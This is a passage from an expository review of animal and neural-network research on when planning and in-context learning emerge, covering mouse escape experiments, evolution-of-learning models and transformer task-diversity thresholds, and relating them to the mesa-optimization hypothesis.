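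The habit-following prey is also a weak baseline. It commits to a whole path and then ignores the predator, whereas a network trained without any search can still respond to what it sees at each step. A grid of 225 cells has at most 225 × 225 = 50,625 combinations of prey and predator positions, so for one layout, a table of that size could store a good move for every case in which the predator is visible. Mugan and MacIver didn't test prey that react this way, so their results show that planning beats rigid routines in cluttered worlds, but not that it beats well-trained reactions. If the layout changed every episode, such a table would soon become useless, and the case for planning would be stronger.

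### Planning in the time available

Two years later, the same laboratory compared its planner with live mice in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022). Two mice crossed an arena of movable obstacles to get water while a robot chased them and fired puffs of air when it got close. The mice avoided a puff in 86% of 230 runs.

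In simulation, the type of planner used in the 2020 study had to examine 175,000 branches at each step to match the mice. A running mouse covers the distance between cells in about 150 milliseconds, which left the researchers' computer time to examine only about 1,000. The researchers then built a planner that considers only routes between places where the surroundings change sharply from closed to open. It matched the mice with about 100 branches. In 100 runs against the real robot, it survived about as often as the mice did, but the original planner, with the same time limit, did not.

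The improved planner succeeds because the researchers gave it information about where planning is likely to help. This supports the objection to the toy model, which is that a useful optimizer needs knowledge of its domain. An animal or a network would have to acquire that knowledge as well as the ability to plan, which makes planning harder to evolve or learn.

Espinosa and colleagues also argue that prey need to plan because they can't learn from an encounter that kills them. This is a reason to be careful with the comparison to training, because a network can lose millions of simulated chases and improve after each one. It can therefore learn good reactions to dangers that an individual animal would have to foresee. Natural selection also acts through deaths, but it only changes later generations.

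### Live mice facing a robot

*A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real animals behave like the simulated prey, using eight mice in a moderately cluttered arena and two in an empty one. In the empty arena, the mice ran along the walls when the robot was present, as the simulated prey had. In the cluttered arena, the mice used about four distinct groups of routes while the robot was there and about one after the researchers removed it. They also paused more often when it was there. All eight sometimes peeked at the robot from behind an obstacle, or let it approach and then escaped along the path it had left open.

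The mice's behaviour around the robot fits the prediction that moderate clutter produces flexibility, but Lai and colleagues say it doesn't establish planning. A mouse might freeze in fear when it sees the robot and run when the robot comes near, which would look like luring but require no forethought. The researchers also chose their examples of peeking and luring by hand. The robot moved at about a third of the mouse's speed, whereas the simulated predator was faster than its prey. In earlier tests with faster robots, the mice tended to run along the walls instead, as one would expect if they had less time to deliberate, though the researchers haven't studied this thoroughly.

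A program that plans doesn't necessarily peek either. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning program (one that learns from rewards) in a simulation of the same arena. Its designers built it to learn a model of its surroundings and use that model to search for good actions. It reached the goal about 80% of the time, close to the mice's 86%, but it took almost direct routes and never waited at the entrance, whereas mice waited in about 28% of runs. Its waiting rate rose to about 32% after the researchers made bad outcomes weigh far more in training and added a penalty for situations where its choice of action mattered a lot. The program could plan all along and became more cautious because its training objective changed, so peeking and waiting are poor evidence for or against planning.

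### How mice choose an escape route

Mice fleeing sudden danger have even less time, and can react to a threat in about a quarter of a second. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) studied how mice decide where to run. They let mice explore raised platforms with two paths to a shelter, then played a threatening sound or showed a threatening image. When the paths were the same length, mice chose the right-hand one 49% of the time. When the left-hand path was about twice as long, they chose the right-hand one 83% of the time. They also preferred paths that started out toward the shelter.

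The mice showed these preferences the first time they faced a threat, after exploring for about eleven minutes and making only about four full trips between the threat area and the shelter. They had to learn the layout, but apparently didn't have to learn that short, direct routes are safer. Claudi and colleagues conclude that mice are born with this rule, so natural selection had, in effect, already done part of the computation.

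The researchers also trained simple programs on the routes that real mice had taken while exploring, which averaged about 750 steps. A program that learned the value of actions only by trial and error never reached the shelter. Two programs that built a model of the arena learned to reach it from more than half of the exploration records, and when they did, they almost always took the shorter path. This suggests that mice learn something about the arena's structure. The researchers note, though, that a simple learning rule might be enough if the mouse also had built-in knowledge, such as a way to estimate distance from its own movement.

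When the researchers swapped the long and short paths, the mice's preference switched too, but only after they had explored the new layout for about fifteen minutes, so this doesn't establish planning. Related work from the same laboratory comes closer to testing for planning, and the mice did poorly. Cashin-Garbutt (2021) reports in *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals*, an account from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London, that mice learned to run to the edge of an obstacle on their way to shelter. They learned this through spontaneous practice runs while exploring, and could still do it in the dark. But when the researchers removed the obstacle, the mice kept running to where its edge had been, even though they could now go straight to the shelter. They were just as inflexible when looking for food, so time pressure does not seem to be the whole explanation.

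Other tasks may bring out more flexible behaviour. In a preprint, *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) had mice find visually marked goals in complex mazes, with a new random start and goal on every trial. Mice can't solve this task by memorizing a single path, and the researchers designed it to distinguish planning from habit and from simply heading towards the goal. They conclude that mice plan routes flexibly. The mazes offer many routes and the best one changes from trial to trial, both features that made planning worthwhile in the simulations.

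## Recurrent networks that learn only when a lifetime is long enough

The simulated prey faced a predator that moved during the chase. Animals also face change between generations, and these two kinds of change have opposite effects on the value of learning.

Suppose red berries are the nutritious ones in one generation and blue berries in the next. An inborn preference for red will often be wrong, but an animal that tries both colours early on can eat well for the rest of its life. If the nutritious colour changes every hour, what the animal learns is soon out of date. If it is always red, an animal born preferring red does as well as one that learns to, and it wastes no meals on blue berries.

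The behavioural ecologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that learning is advantageous when the environment changes a lot between generations but little within a lifetime, as Bergman and Feldman (1994) explain in *On the Evolution of Learning*. Instinct becomes unreliable when the environment changes between generations, and past experience becomes unreliable when it changes within a lifetime.

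### Fruit flies in designed environments

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this idea on fruit flies using experimental evolution, in which researchers design an environment and let animals survive and breed in it instead of choosing the parents themselves. The environments differed in how well a fly's own experience predicted the better option and in how often one fixed choice was better. According to Dunlap-Lehtilä's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the experiment ran for 30 generations.

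Hollis and Guillette explain in *Associative Learning in Insects* that learning evolved only where experience was more reliable than a fixed choice. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015) report in *Experimental Evolution and Economics* that some environments selected against learning.

Selection also affected what the flies learned about. In another experiment in the dissertation, flies that evolved for 40 generations with reliable smells became better at learning about smells than about colours, while those that evolved with reliable colours became better at learning about colours. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, describe such animals as "prepared" to learn from some experiences more than others. A varied environment can therefore select for learning about particular cues, not just for a general ability to learn.

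Hollis and Guillette doubt that such experiments explain where learning comes from. Insects from many groups can learn associations, even antlion larvae, which sit and wait for their prey. Hollis and Guillette propose that any nervous system can do this, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when selection overrides the ability. If so, selection in the flies was adjusting an ability that already existed, as with the birds whose large brains came before their variable habitats.

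### Which kind of change varied training provides

In meta-learning, the rules usually change between episodes but not within one. If an episode corresponds to a lifetime, this is the best case for learning in Stephens's account. "Varied training" can also mean changing the rules partway through an episode, which would make experience less reliable and could make learning less useful.

Even in the best case, learning helps only if a lifetime is long enough for the learner to use what it finds out. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated how long a lifetime must be for a simple gambling task and then trained networks on it.

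### A sure arm and an uncertain arm

The agent plays a slot machine with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other arm's average payout, μ, is fixed for each life and drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp, so this arm is usually worse than the first but occasionally better. Within a life, its individual payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σl.

Lange and Sprekeler call σp the ecological uncertainty. They use σl as a stand-in for task complexity, because an agent needs more pulls to judge a noisier arm.

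The best strategy is to pull the uncertain arm some number of times, then settle on whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is:

n* = argmaxₙ [ −n + E[ (T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0) ] ]

- T is the lifetime, meaning the total number of pulls.
- n is the number of exploratory pulls. Each loses 1 on average, which gives the −n.
- μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after exploring. It combines the payouts seen so far with the prior expectation of −1.
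- p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the estimate comes out positive, in which case the agent stays with the uncertain arm for the remaining T − n pulls.
- E means the average over all the machines and payouts the agent could meet.

Without noise (σl = 0), a single pull reveals μ exactly but loses 1 on average. If μ is positive, the agent collects it on each of the T − 1 remaining pulls, and otherwise it switches to the sure arm. With σp = 1, knowing μ gains the agent an average of 0.083 per remaining pull, so it needs about twelve more pulls to make up for the first. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if T is greater than about 13.

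| σp | Lives in which the uncertain arm is better | Average gain per later pull from knowing μ | Lifetime at which one pull breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | About 560,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | About 237 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | About 13 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.40 | About 3.5 |

In every row, each life brings a machine with new odds. However many machines an agent with σp = 0.5 meets, the sure arm would be the right choice on about 98% of them. If the agent has only 100 pulls per life, its best policy is never to try the other arm. As with the grouse, variety favours learning only if it requires different behaviour often enough and an agent loses enough by treating every life alike.

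The reliability rule from the fly experiment doesn't fully account for this result. With σp = 1 and no noise, experience is perfectly reliable and the fixed choice is right in only 84% of lives, so the rule favours learning. Yet an agent with ten pulls does better without learning, because it would have to use some of those pulls to gain experience.

### How noise makes learning stop abruptly

When rewards are noisy, the agent needs several pulls to judge the uncertain arm, and each one leaves fewer pulls in which to use what it learned. The table below gives the average total reward over a lifetime of 100 pulls with σp = 1, calculated from the formula.

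| Noise (σl) | No exploration | 1 pull | 2 pulls | 3 pulls | 4 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.6 |

As noise increases, the best number of exploratory pulls first rises from one to two and then to three, which is very slightly better than two when σl = 1.5. By σl = 1.6, the best number has dropped to zero. When σl = 2, exploring is worthwhile only if the agent's lifetime is longer than about 163 pulls, compared with about 13 without noise.

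This abrupt change resembles the one in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model with a start-up cost, but the cause is different. In the gamble, an agent that is already able to learn could still do better by not learning.

In the row for σl = 1.5, exploring two or three times is slightly better than never exploring, but exploring once is worse than either. This also creates a problem for training. A network that explores about once per life could improve by exploring more or by exploring less, so gradient descent could easily lead to a network that never explores.

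### What the trained networks did

Lange and Sprekeler trained small recurrent networks, each with 48 memory units, across a wide range of σp and σl. At each step, a network received its previous action, the reward that followed and the time elapsed in the current life. The weights stayed fixed during a life, so a network could adapt only through its memory.

The researchers measured exploration by counting how often the trained networks pulled the uncertain arm on new machines where that arm always averaged −1. The results closely followed the formula. In some conditions the networks explored before settling on an arm, and in others they chose the sure arm from the start. The boundary between these conditions shifted with lifetime as predicted, so networks with longer lives learned in noisier worlds. The formula uses the exact values of T, σp and σl, whereas the networks had to adapt to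 them through training.

The networks' internal activity also differed. In a network that learned, the memory settled into one of two states, depending on which arm was better. In a network trained where learning isn't worthwhile, the memory settled into the same state every time, and the network chose the sure arm even on machines where the other arm was better.

The researchers then trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions, with task settings just inside the boundary of the region where learning is the better strategy. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned. All 1,000 behaved similarly when the settings were further from the boundary.

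The northern birds also split into two groups, but the researchers could only guess at the birds' starting points. Here the tasks, network design and training method were the same, so only chance could have separated the networks. Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from averages over many trained networks, because the average of a network that never explores and one that explores ten times matches neither network. Their warning applies to their own chart of exploration across conditions, which averages five training runs for each setting and so would blur any split near the boundary.

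The researchers rewarded the networks for behaving randomly early in training and gradually removed this reward, which they found important for successful training. A different schedule might also change how many networks end up on each side of the split.

### Longer lives in a maze

The second experiment used a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The small reward was in the same place in every life, the medium one was in one of five places, and the large one was in one of eleven places along the far edges. The agent started each life in the bottom left corner and returned there each time it reached a reward. It couldn't see the rewards and had to find them by walking into them. Once it had found one, it could keep going back to it for the rest of its life.

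The agents developed three strategies, depending on how long their lives were in training. Those with short lives repeatedly walked straight to the pink object, those with longer lives searched for the yellow object, and those with the longest lives searched for the green one. Lange and Sprekeler illustrate the three strategies with agents trained on lives of 10, 20 and 50 steps.

Agents with longer lives combined learning with fixed knowledge. After finding the green object, they returned to it by a shorter route than they had taken while exploring. When too little time remained for another trip, they went instead to the pink object, whose position never changed, so they didn't have to search for it. This fits a warning by Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, that describing behaviour as either learned or innate ignores how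 the two might interact as they evolve.

The strategies didn't transfer well to lives of other lengths. When the researchers tested agents on lifetimes longer or shorter than the one they were trained on, reward per step fell as the difference grew. An agent trained on short lives would probably keep collecting the small reward in a long life, even though searching would yield more, and one trained on long lives would probably spend a short life searching for something it has no time to use.

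A network's failure to adapt in a test therefore doesn't show that its training tasks were too uniform, because the tasks could have been very diverse but too short. A language model's lifetime is harder to define, since it could be a prompt, a conversation or the whole of training.

### The same pattern under simulated natural selection

Gradient descent might be responsible for some of these results. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) used simulated natural selection instead. Each of 1,000 individuals had a ten-node network that predicted food quality from a cue such as colour. At the start of life, an individual could spend time sampling food, and a learning rule adjusted four of its network's weights whenever a prediction was wrong. It then foraged for the rest of its life, and individuals that gathered more energy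 had more offspring. The offspring inherited the weights their parent was born with, with occasional mutations, but not what their parent had learned.

The best food changed only between generations. When it changed every generation, learning persisted, and individuals with a lifespan of 500 steps typically spent about 17 of them learning. When the best food changed only slightly and once every 100 generations, learning tended to disappear, because selection could adjust inborn preferences quickly enough to keep up. With a lifespan of only 50 steps, learning evolved less often, especially where changes were small or rare. Where it evolved, individuals spent fewer steps learning, but those steps made up a larger share of their lives.

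Runs with identical settings also ended differently, as they had under gradient descent. Some populations lost the ability to learn even though keeping it might have made them fitter, and some of those later regained it. Kozielska and Weissing suspect that the network each population had evolved made learning more or less effective, but they couldn't confirm this.

The simulation doesn't show learning arising from nothing, because the researchers built in the learning rule and initially fixed the length of the learning period. They held it at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations before letting it evolve, to keep it from shrinking to zero while the networks still performed too poorly to benefit from learning.

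The populations that lost learning in slowly changing worlds suggest another way a trained network could do without it. In Lange and Sprekeler's training, every life brings a new machine, so the weights can't track the changes. A network that developers keep retraining as its tasks change is more like those populations. Its weights could track the changes, so it would have less need to adapt during an episode.

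### Complex tasks and short lives

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model leaves out the length of the agent's lifetime. In the gamble, the agent has to gather information first, and it benefits from that information only in the time that remains. Greater diversity, as measured by σp, makes learning more valuable, but noise can cancel this out.

Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hard-code both behaviour that always works and behaviour that is too complex to learn in the available time. Their experiments support the narrower claim that training may produce a simple rule that works tolerably well on average when a task is hard to work out within an episode. The networks with short lives had a safe default built in, such as pulling the sure arm or walking to the pink object, rather than a complicated skill, and they missed any extra reward the skill would have earned.

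How long an agent can use what it learns also depends on how long that knowledge stays true. The researchers kept each machine and maze the same throughout a life, but suspect that if conditions changed during a life, how long they stayed similar would play much the same role as lifetime. If so, an episode of 10,000 steps whose rules change every ten steps would favour learning about as much as an episode of ten steps.

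For these networks, the only disadvantage of learning was the time it took, since they had the same number of memory units whether they learned or not. In animals, the ability to learn can also be a disadvantage in itself. Burnham and colleagues describe an experiment in which flies that had evolved to learn better did worse when they competed with other flies for survival.

### Learning without search

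Lange and Sprekeler gave their agents a memory and included past rewards in their input. Without these, an agent could not know which arm had given more reward. The experiments therefore show when gradient descent uses a capacity for learning that the designers provided. If Hollis and Guillette are right about nervous systems, the fly experiments have the same limitation.

The agents learned within their lifetimes, but the gamble gives no reason to think that any of them searched through options using an objective. The researchers did that when they calculated the expected reward for each possible number of exploratory pulls and picked the number with the highest. A running tally and a simple rule would again be enough for the network, as long as it also kept track of the time.

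The agents' behavior in the maze comes closer to planning. Lange and Sprekeler see "clear hallmarks of model-based behavior" in the shorter routes and in the switch to the pink object near the end of a life. The agents also chose more randomly when two moves led to the goal equally fast, which Lange and Sprekeler take as a sign that they had learned how moves lead from cell to cell. However, trained reactions could explain all three. The grid was small and the agents practised on it for a million lives, enough to learn a good move for each combination of cell, remembered goal and time left. Their training also rewarded some randomness, so choosing randomly between equally good moves would have brought slightly more reward whether or not they predicted anything.

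A better test would be to block the usual path to the green object after an agent has found it, because an agent that plans should take the best detour as soon as it learns of the block.

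## Transformers trained on few tasks or many

Lange and Sprekeler gave their networks a new machine in every life, so the networks had no answers to store. When training repeats a limited pool of tasks, a network can do well either by storing the tasks and recognizing which one it has been given, or by learning a method that also works on tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers have varied the number of tasks in the pool to see which of the two results from training.

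Most of this work uses transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer's attention layers let it use earlier parts of its input when it computes the next output, which allows it to learn in context.

### Two ideal predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict numbers from examples. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input x is also a list of eight numbers, and its output y is w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈ plus random noise. The network receives 16 inputs in a row and predicts each output from its input and the input-output pairs before it.

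The researchers drew a pool of M tasks at random before training. Each training sequence used one task from the pool, with fresh inputs and fresh noise, so a few tasks could supply millions of different sequences. M therefore measures task diversity separately from the amount of data.

Linear regression is useful here because researchers can calculate the best possible predictions. If the task must come from the pool, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of all the tasks in it:

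weight of task i ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that task i would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. A task that fits the examples well gets a large weight. This is the memorizing predictor. If w could be anything, the best estimate comes from ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs so far, one per row, and y holds their outputs. Without the term σ²I (σ² times the identity matrix), this is ordinary least squares, which picks the w with the smallest squared error on the examples. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero so it doesn't follow the noise too closely.

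Suppose, for illustration, that w is a single number, the pool contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and the examples happen to have no noise. The two predictors then give these estimates of w:

| Inputs seen so far | True w | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (in the pool) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 (in the pool) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 (new) | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 (new) | 1.00 | 1.90 |

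The memorizing predictor needs only one example to identify a task from the pool, but its estimate is limited to the tasks it has stored. No predictor can do better in training, because all the training tasks come from the pool.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

The base model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it performed like the memorizing predictor, doing very well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression. It did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor, but worse on the training tasks than it could have.

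This change was gradual, but a sharp boundary appeared when the researchers varied the amount of data. More sequences from the same tasks helped the network memorize those tasks when the pool held up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but moved it closer to ridge regression when the pool held 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data the network would switch abruptly from memorization to ridge regression at a threshold between these two sizes.

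A small model with four layers had a lower threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵ (2,900) tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold. When trained on fewer tasks, it came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved back towards the memorizing predictor. Researchers call this transient generalization.

Above the threshold, the transformer also did better than a memorizing predictor that treated each stored task as a range of similar tasks, even when the researchers chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the transformer was not just relying on an approximate memory of its training tasks. The threshold also grew slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for lists of 8 numbers to 2¹⁶ for lists of 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A network that covered this space with stored tasks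 would need far more of them.

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model also has a threshold in the number of situations, but its searching model takes over because it performs better in training. In the transformers, the general method takes over despite performing worse in training, so something other than training performance must explain the change.

### Larger models store more tasks

Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold, but the networks also predicted less accurately. Making the small model wider or deeper raised the threshold. Widening the base model made no difference, and Raventós and colleagues suspect it was already too large for extra width to matter.

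In their 2019 paper on learned optimization, Hubinger and colleagues expected larger models to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because training can choose from a wider range of algorithms. They also expected a limit on model size to favour compressed policies, since a small model has to perform as well as it can with limited capacity. They present both as reasons why training might produce search, but as a model grows, the first reason gets stronger and the second gets weaker.

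The regression results show both effects. For lists of 32 numbers, only a larger transformer could match ridge regression. Once a network is large enough for the general method, extra capacity mostly lets it memorize more tasks, so it needs a more diverse pool before it stops relying on memorization. This doesn't refute the 2019 expectation, which applied only if training rewards an optimizer. Regression on a fixed pool rewards memorizing instead. But a larger model trained on the same tasks may be less general.

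### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade between two things, how well a predictor does in training (its loss) and how complicated it is. They trained transformers on regression, on classification, and on guessing the next ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of balls. In all three, the networks behaved like a memorizing predictor, a generalizing one, or a mixture of the two. The researchers therefore modelled a network's output as a weighted average, where the memorizing predictor has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and

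η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

- N is the amount of training.
- ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks.
- ΔK^β is a penalty for the memorizing predictor's extra complexity.
- α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to the networks' behaviour.

They estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data and measuring the compressed size. The memorizing predictor includes a list of its tasks, so its complexity grows with the task pool, while the generalizing predictor's stays the same.

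Early in training, N is small and the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more and eventually outweighs the penalty. With γ = 1, α = 0.5, a loss difference of 0.1 and a penalty of 10, all chosen for illustration, the memorizing predictor's weight is 0.7% after 2,500 training steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. If a bigger pool doubled the penalty and halved the loss difference, the halfway point would move from 10,000 steps to 160,000. Someone who stopped training at 50,000 steps would find that the small-pool network had memorized and the big-pool network had generalized, and might think the difference was permanent.

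With three constants for each kind of problem, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions throughout training, including in conditions the researchers left out of the fitting. Its average R² for regression, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.97. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted penalty for complexity shrank as width increased, which agrees with the effect of model size in the earlier experiments.

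The formula is weaker as evidence about causes. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that a program's compressed size may not match how hard the program is for a transformer to implement, and the constant β adjusts for some of the difference. They also studied problems in which two predictors explain almost everything a network does, but networks trained on richer data probably have many more solutions available.

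Similarly, populations in Kozielska and Weissing's simulated evolution tended to lose learning when their worlds changed slowly. In both cases, long exposure to the same conditions favoured stored answers over learning, although in the simulation slow change, rather than a limited pool, made storage possible.

### Whether generalization lasts

The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that further training only brought their networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, at least in the urn problem, and think the threshold depends on how long the network is trained. Under their formula, though, the drift could take practically forever if the pool of tasks is so large that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

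Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move among ten states with probabilities that depend on the current state. Each chain has its own table of probabilities, and the number of chains in the pool is the task diversity. The researchers found evidence of two thresholds, with different causes:

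| Chains in the pool | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes without ever learning the best general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns the general method, then eventually memorizes |
| More than about 7,000 | Keeps the general method however long it trains |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each method. The general method takes about the same time to form regardless of the size of the pool, but memorizing takes longer when there are more chains to store, and whichever starts to work first holds back the other. Slowing the learning of the general method roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which makes memorizing faster, raised it tenfold.

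Near this threshold, whether a network forms the general method depends on chance. The researchers trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting conditions. Some formed the method early, and the rest had not formed it by the end of training. Lange and Sprekeler's 1,000 networks split the same way near their own boundary.

The upper threshold depends on how much the network can store. Near this threshold, halving the remaining distance to it makes generalization last about four times as long before memorization takes over. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network would never memorize. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, was about 5,000.

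If regression works the same way, Wurgaft and colleagues' account holds when the network can store the pool of tasks, and Raventós and colleagues' holds when the pool is too large to store. In either case, a test after a short training run can't show whether a network's general ability will last.

### What the networks compute

Gibson and colleagues also traced how information flows through their networks, and found different mechanisms for generalizing and memorizing.

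The general method uses an induction head, a pair of attention layers. In the first layer, each position in the sequence records the state before it. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. If the current state is 3, and 3 has been followed twice by 7 and once by 2, the network predicts 7 with a probability of about two thirds. This works for any chain, because the network estimates the probabilities from the sequence.

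To memorize, the network instead uses what the researchers call a task recognition head. It converts each pair of neighbouring states into a code and averages the codes into a single "task vector" that identifies the chain. A later layer uses this vector and the current state to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network predicted using the second chain's probabilities, although the input sequence still came from the first.

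Gradient descent might not be able to find search, because half of a search procedure may be useless. Induction heads pose the same problem, since neither layer's part seems to help without the other. Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified transformer with eight main parameters and found that small statistical quirks make each part slightly useful by itself. For instance, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, so looking at the previous state helps a little. These slight advantages lead training to the point where the two parts begin to work together, and the loss then drops sharply.

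With this quirk removed from the data, the part that depended on it grew more slowly at first, and only through its link with the other part. Gradient descent can therefore assemble a two-part mechanism whose parts are nearly useless alone. A planner needs more parts, including a way to predict outcomes and a way to compare them, and quirks in the data might not help all of them form.

### How many tasks, or how different

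A pool can contain many nearly identical tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the tasks were. They used regression on lists of ten numbers, with each task treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks lay within a set angle of one fixed direction. An angle of 15° gives a narrow cone of similar tasks, and 180° includes every direction.

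Networks trained on narrow cones did well on new tasks inside the cone and badly outside it. Once the training cone reached about 120°, networks did equally well in every direction, including those they had never trained on. With noisy examples, this happened at about 135°. When examples were scarce, networks trained on narrow cones did better than ordinary least squares on tasks inside their cone.

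In ten dimensions, a cone of 120° contains about 94% of all directions, and a cone of 135° contains over 99%, so the 120° figure is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the networks could handle tasks outside their training cone, which the ideal predictor for their training tasks could not, because it gives those tasks zero probability. Networks trained on cones of only 45°, which contain less than 1% of all directions, also did better on distant tasks than that ideal predictor.

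Goddard and colleagues varied the angle and the number of tasks together in 480 networks, and both affected the outcome. Some networks memorized their tasks, some generalized only within the cone, and some generalized everywhere. Studies of birds measure something closer to the angle than to the number of tasks, since Sayol and colleagues recorded how much the greenness of a region varied, not how many distinct situations a bird would have to handle.

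Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied the same question mathematically in a one-layer network with simplified attention. They proved that the network can handle any new task that is a combination of its training tasks, even in regions from which it had no examples, but not other tasks. If no training task depended on the tenth input, for instance, the network would not learn to use it. This can't fully explain the cone results, because even tasks in a 15° cone can be combined to give any direction, yet networks trained on narrow cones failed outside them.

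Kwon and colleagues also found that diversity can speed up training. Transformers often make no progress for a long time before their loss suddenly drops. The simplified network spends most of this time learning what the tasks have in common. When it trains on two overlapping groups of tasks, every example includes the shared part, and once the network has learned that part, it learns the rest quickly. A more varied pool can therefore make a general method easier to learn as well as more useful.

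What a network learns depends on its design as well as the number of tasks it trains on. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two simple networks on tasks where the output is a curved function of the inputs. One applies a fixed transformation to the inputs before the attention layer, and the other applies a learned transformation after it. The network with the fixed transformation could memorize a small pool of tasks more accurately after enough training, while the other usually needed fewer training sequences to reach a low error. These results come from a statistical physics method that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched experiments.

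### Whether a transformer learns gradient descent

These networks learn within their lifetimes, but that alone doesn't make them mesa-optimizers. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, which would make the network an optimizer trained by another optimizer. Von Oswald and others used the term "mesa-optimization" in the title of another paper that year.

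A simple network shows why the claim is plausible. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, worked out exactly how the weights of a one-layer network with simplified attention change during training on regression. When there are many examples in the input, the ideal weights give this prediction for a new input x:

prediction = D × average of yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

D is the number of values in each input x, and xᵢ · x is the sum of the products of matching values in xᵢ and x. Gradient descent can also estimate w, starting from w = 0 and minimizing half the average squared error on the examples. Its first step sets w to the step size times the average of yᵢxᵢ. With a step size of D, the resulting prediction is exactly the one above, so a single pass through the network gives the same answer as one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

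A deeper network could take more steps. In the one-number example with a true w of 2 and inputs of 1 and 2, gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives estimates of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in its first three steps. If each layer carried out one step, the network would use an error measure to improve a candidate answer without changing its weights.

The claim that trained transformers do perform gradient descent, not just that they could, is open to objection. Raventós and colleagues point out that researchers had shown how to choose a transformer's weights so that it performs gradient descent on linear regression, but that it takes more experiments to show that trained transformers match those weights. Fu and colleagues, whose paper Goddard and colleagues cite, argue that transformers must instead be using a second-order method, which needs fewer steps because it uses the curvature of the error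 as well as its slope. Second-order methods are still optimizers, so Fu and colleagues dispute which optimizer a transformer learns, not whether it learns one.

A more serious difficulty is that many procedures produce the same predictions. Ridge regression can be solved directly with a formula, or approximately by gradient descent in small steps. A network whose predictions match ridge regression might be using either method, or neither. The one-layer network's computation, for example, is equally well described as an average of the outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. It never compares candidate values of w or calculates an error, so calling it an optimizer under the 2019 definition would be a stretch.

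The Markov-chain networks are further from search, since an induction head looks up earlier cases and averages them. Gibson and colleagues found that a task recognition head can also generalize to new chains if it trains on enough chains and its task vector is large enough. So a network that passes every test on new tasks might be using either kind of head.

### A learner with nothing to pursue

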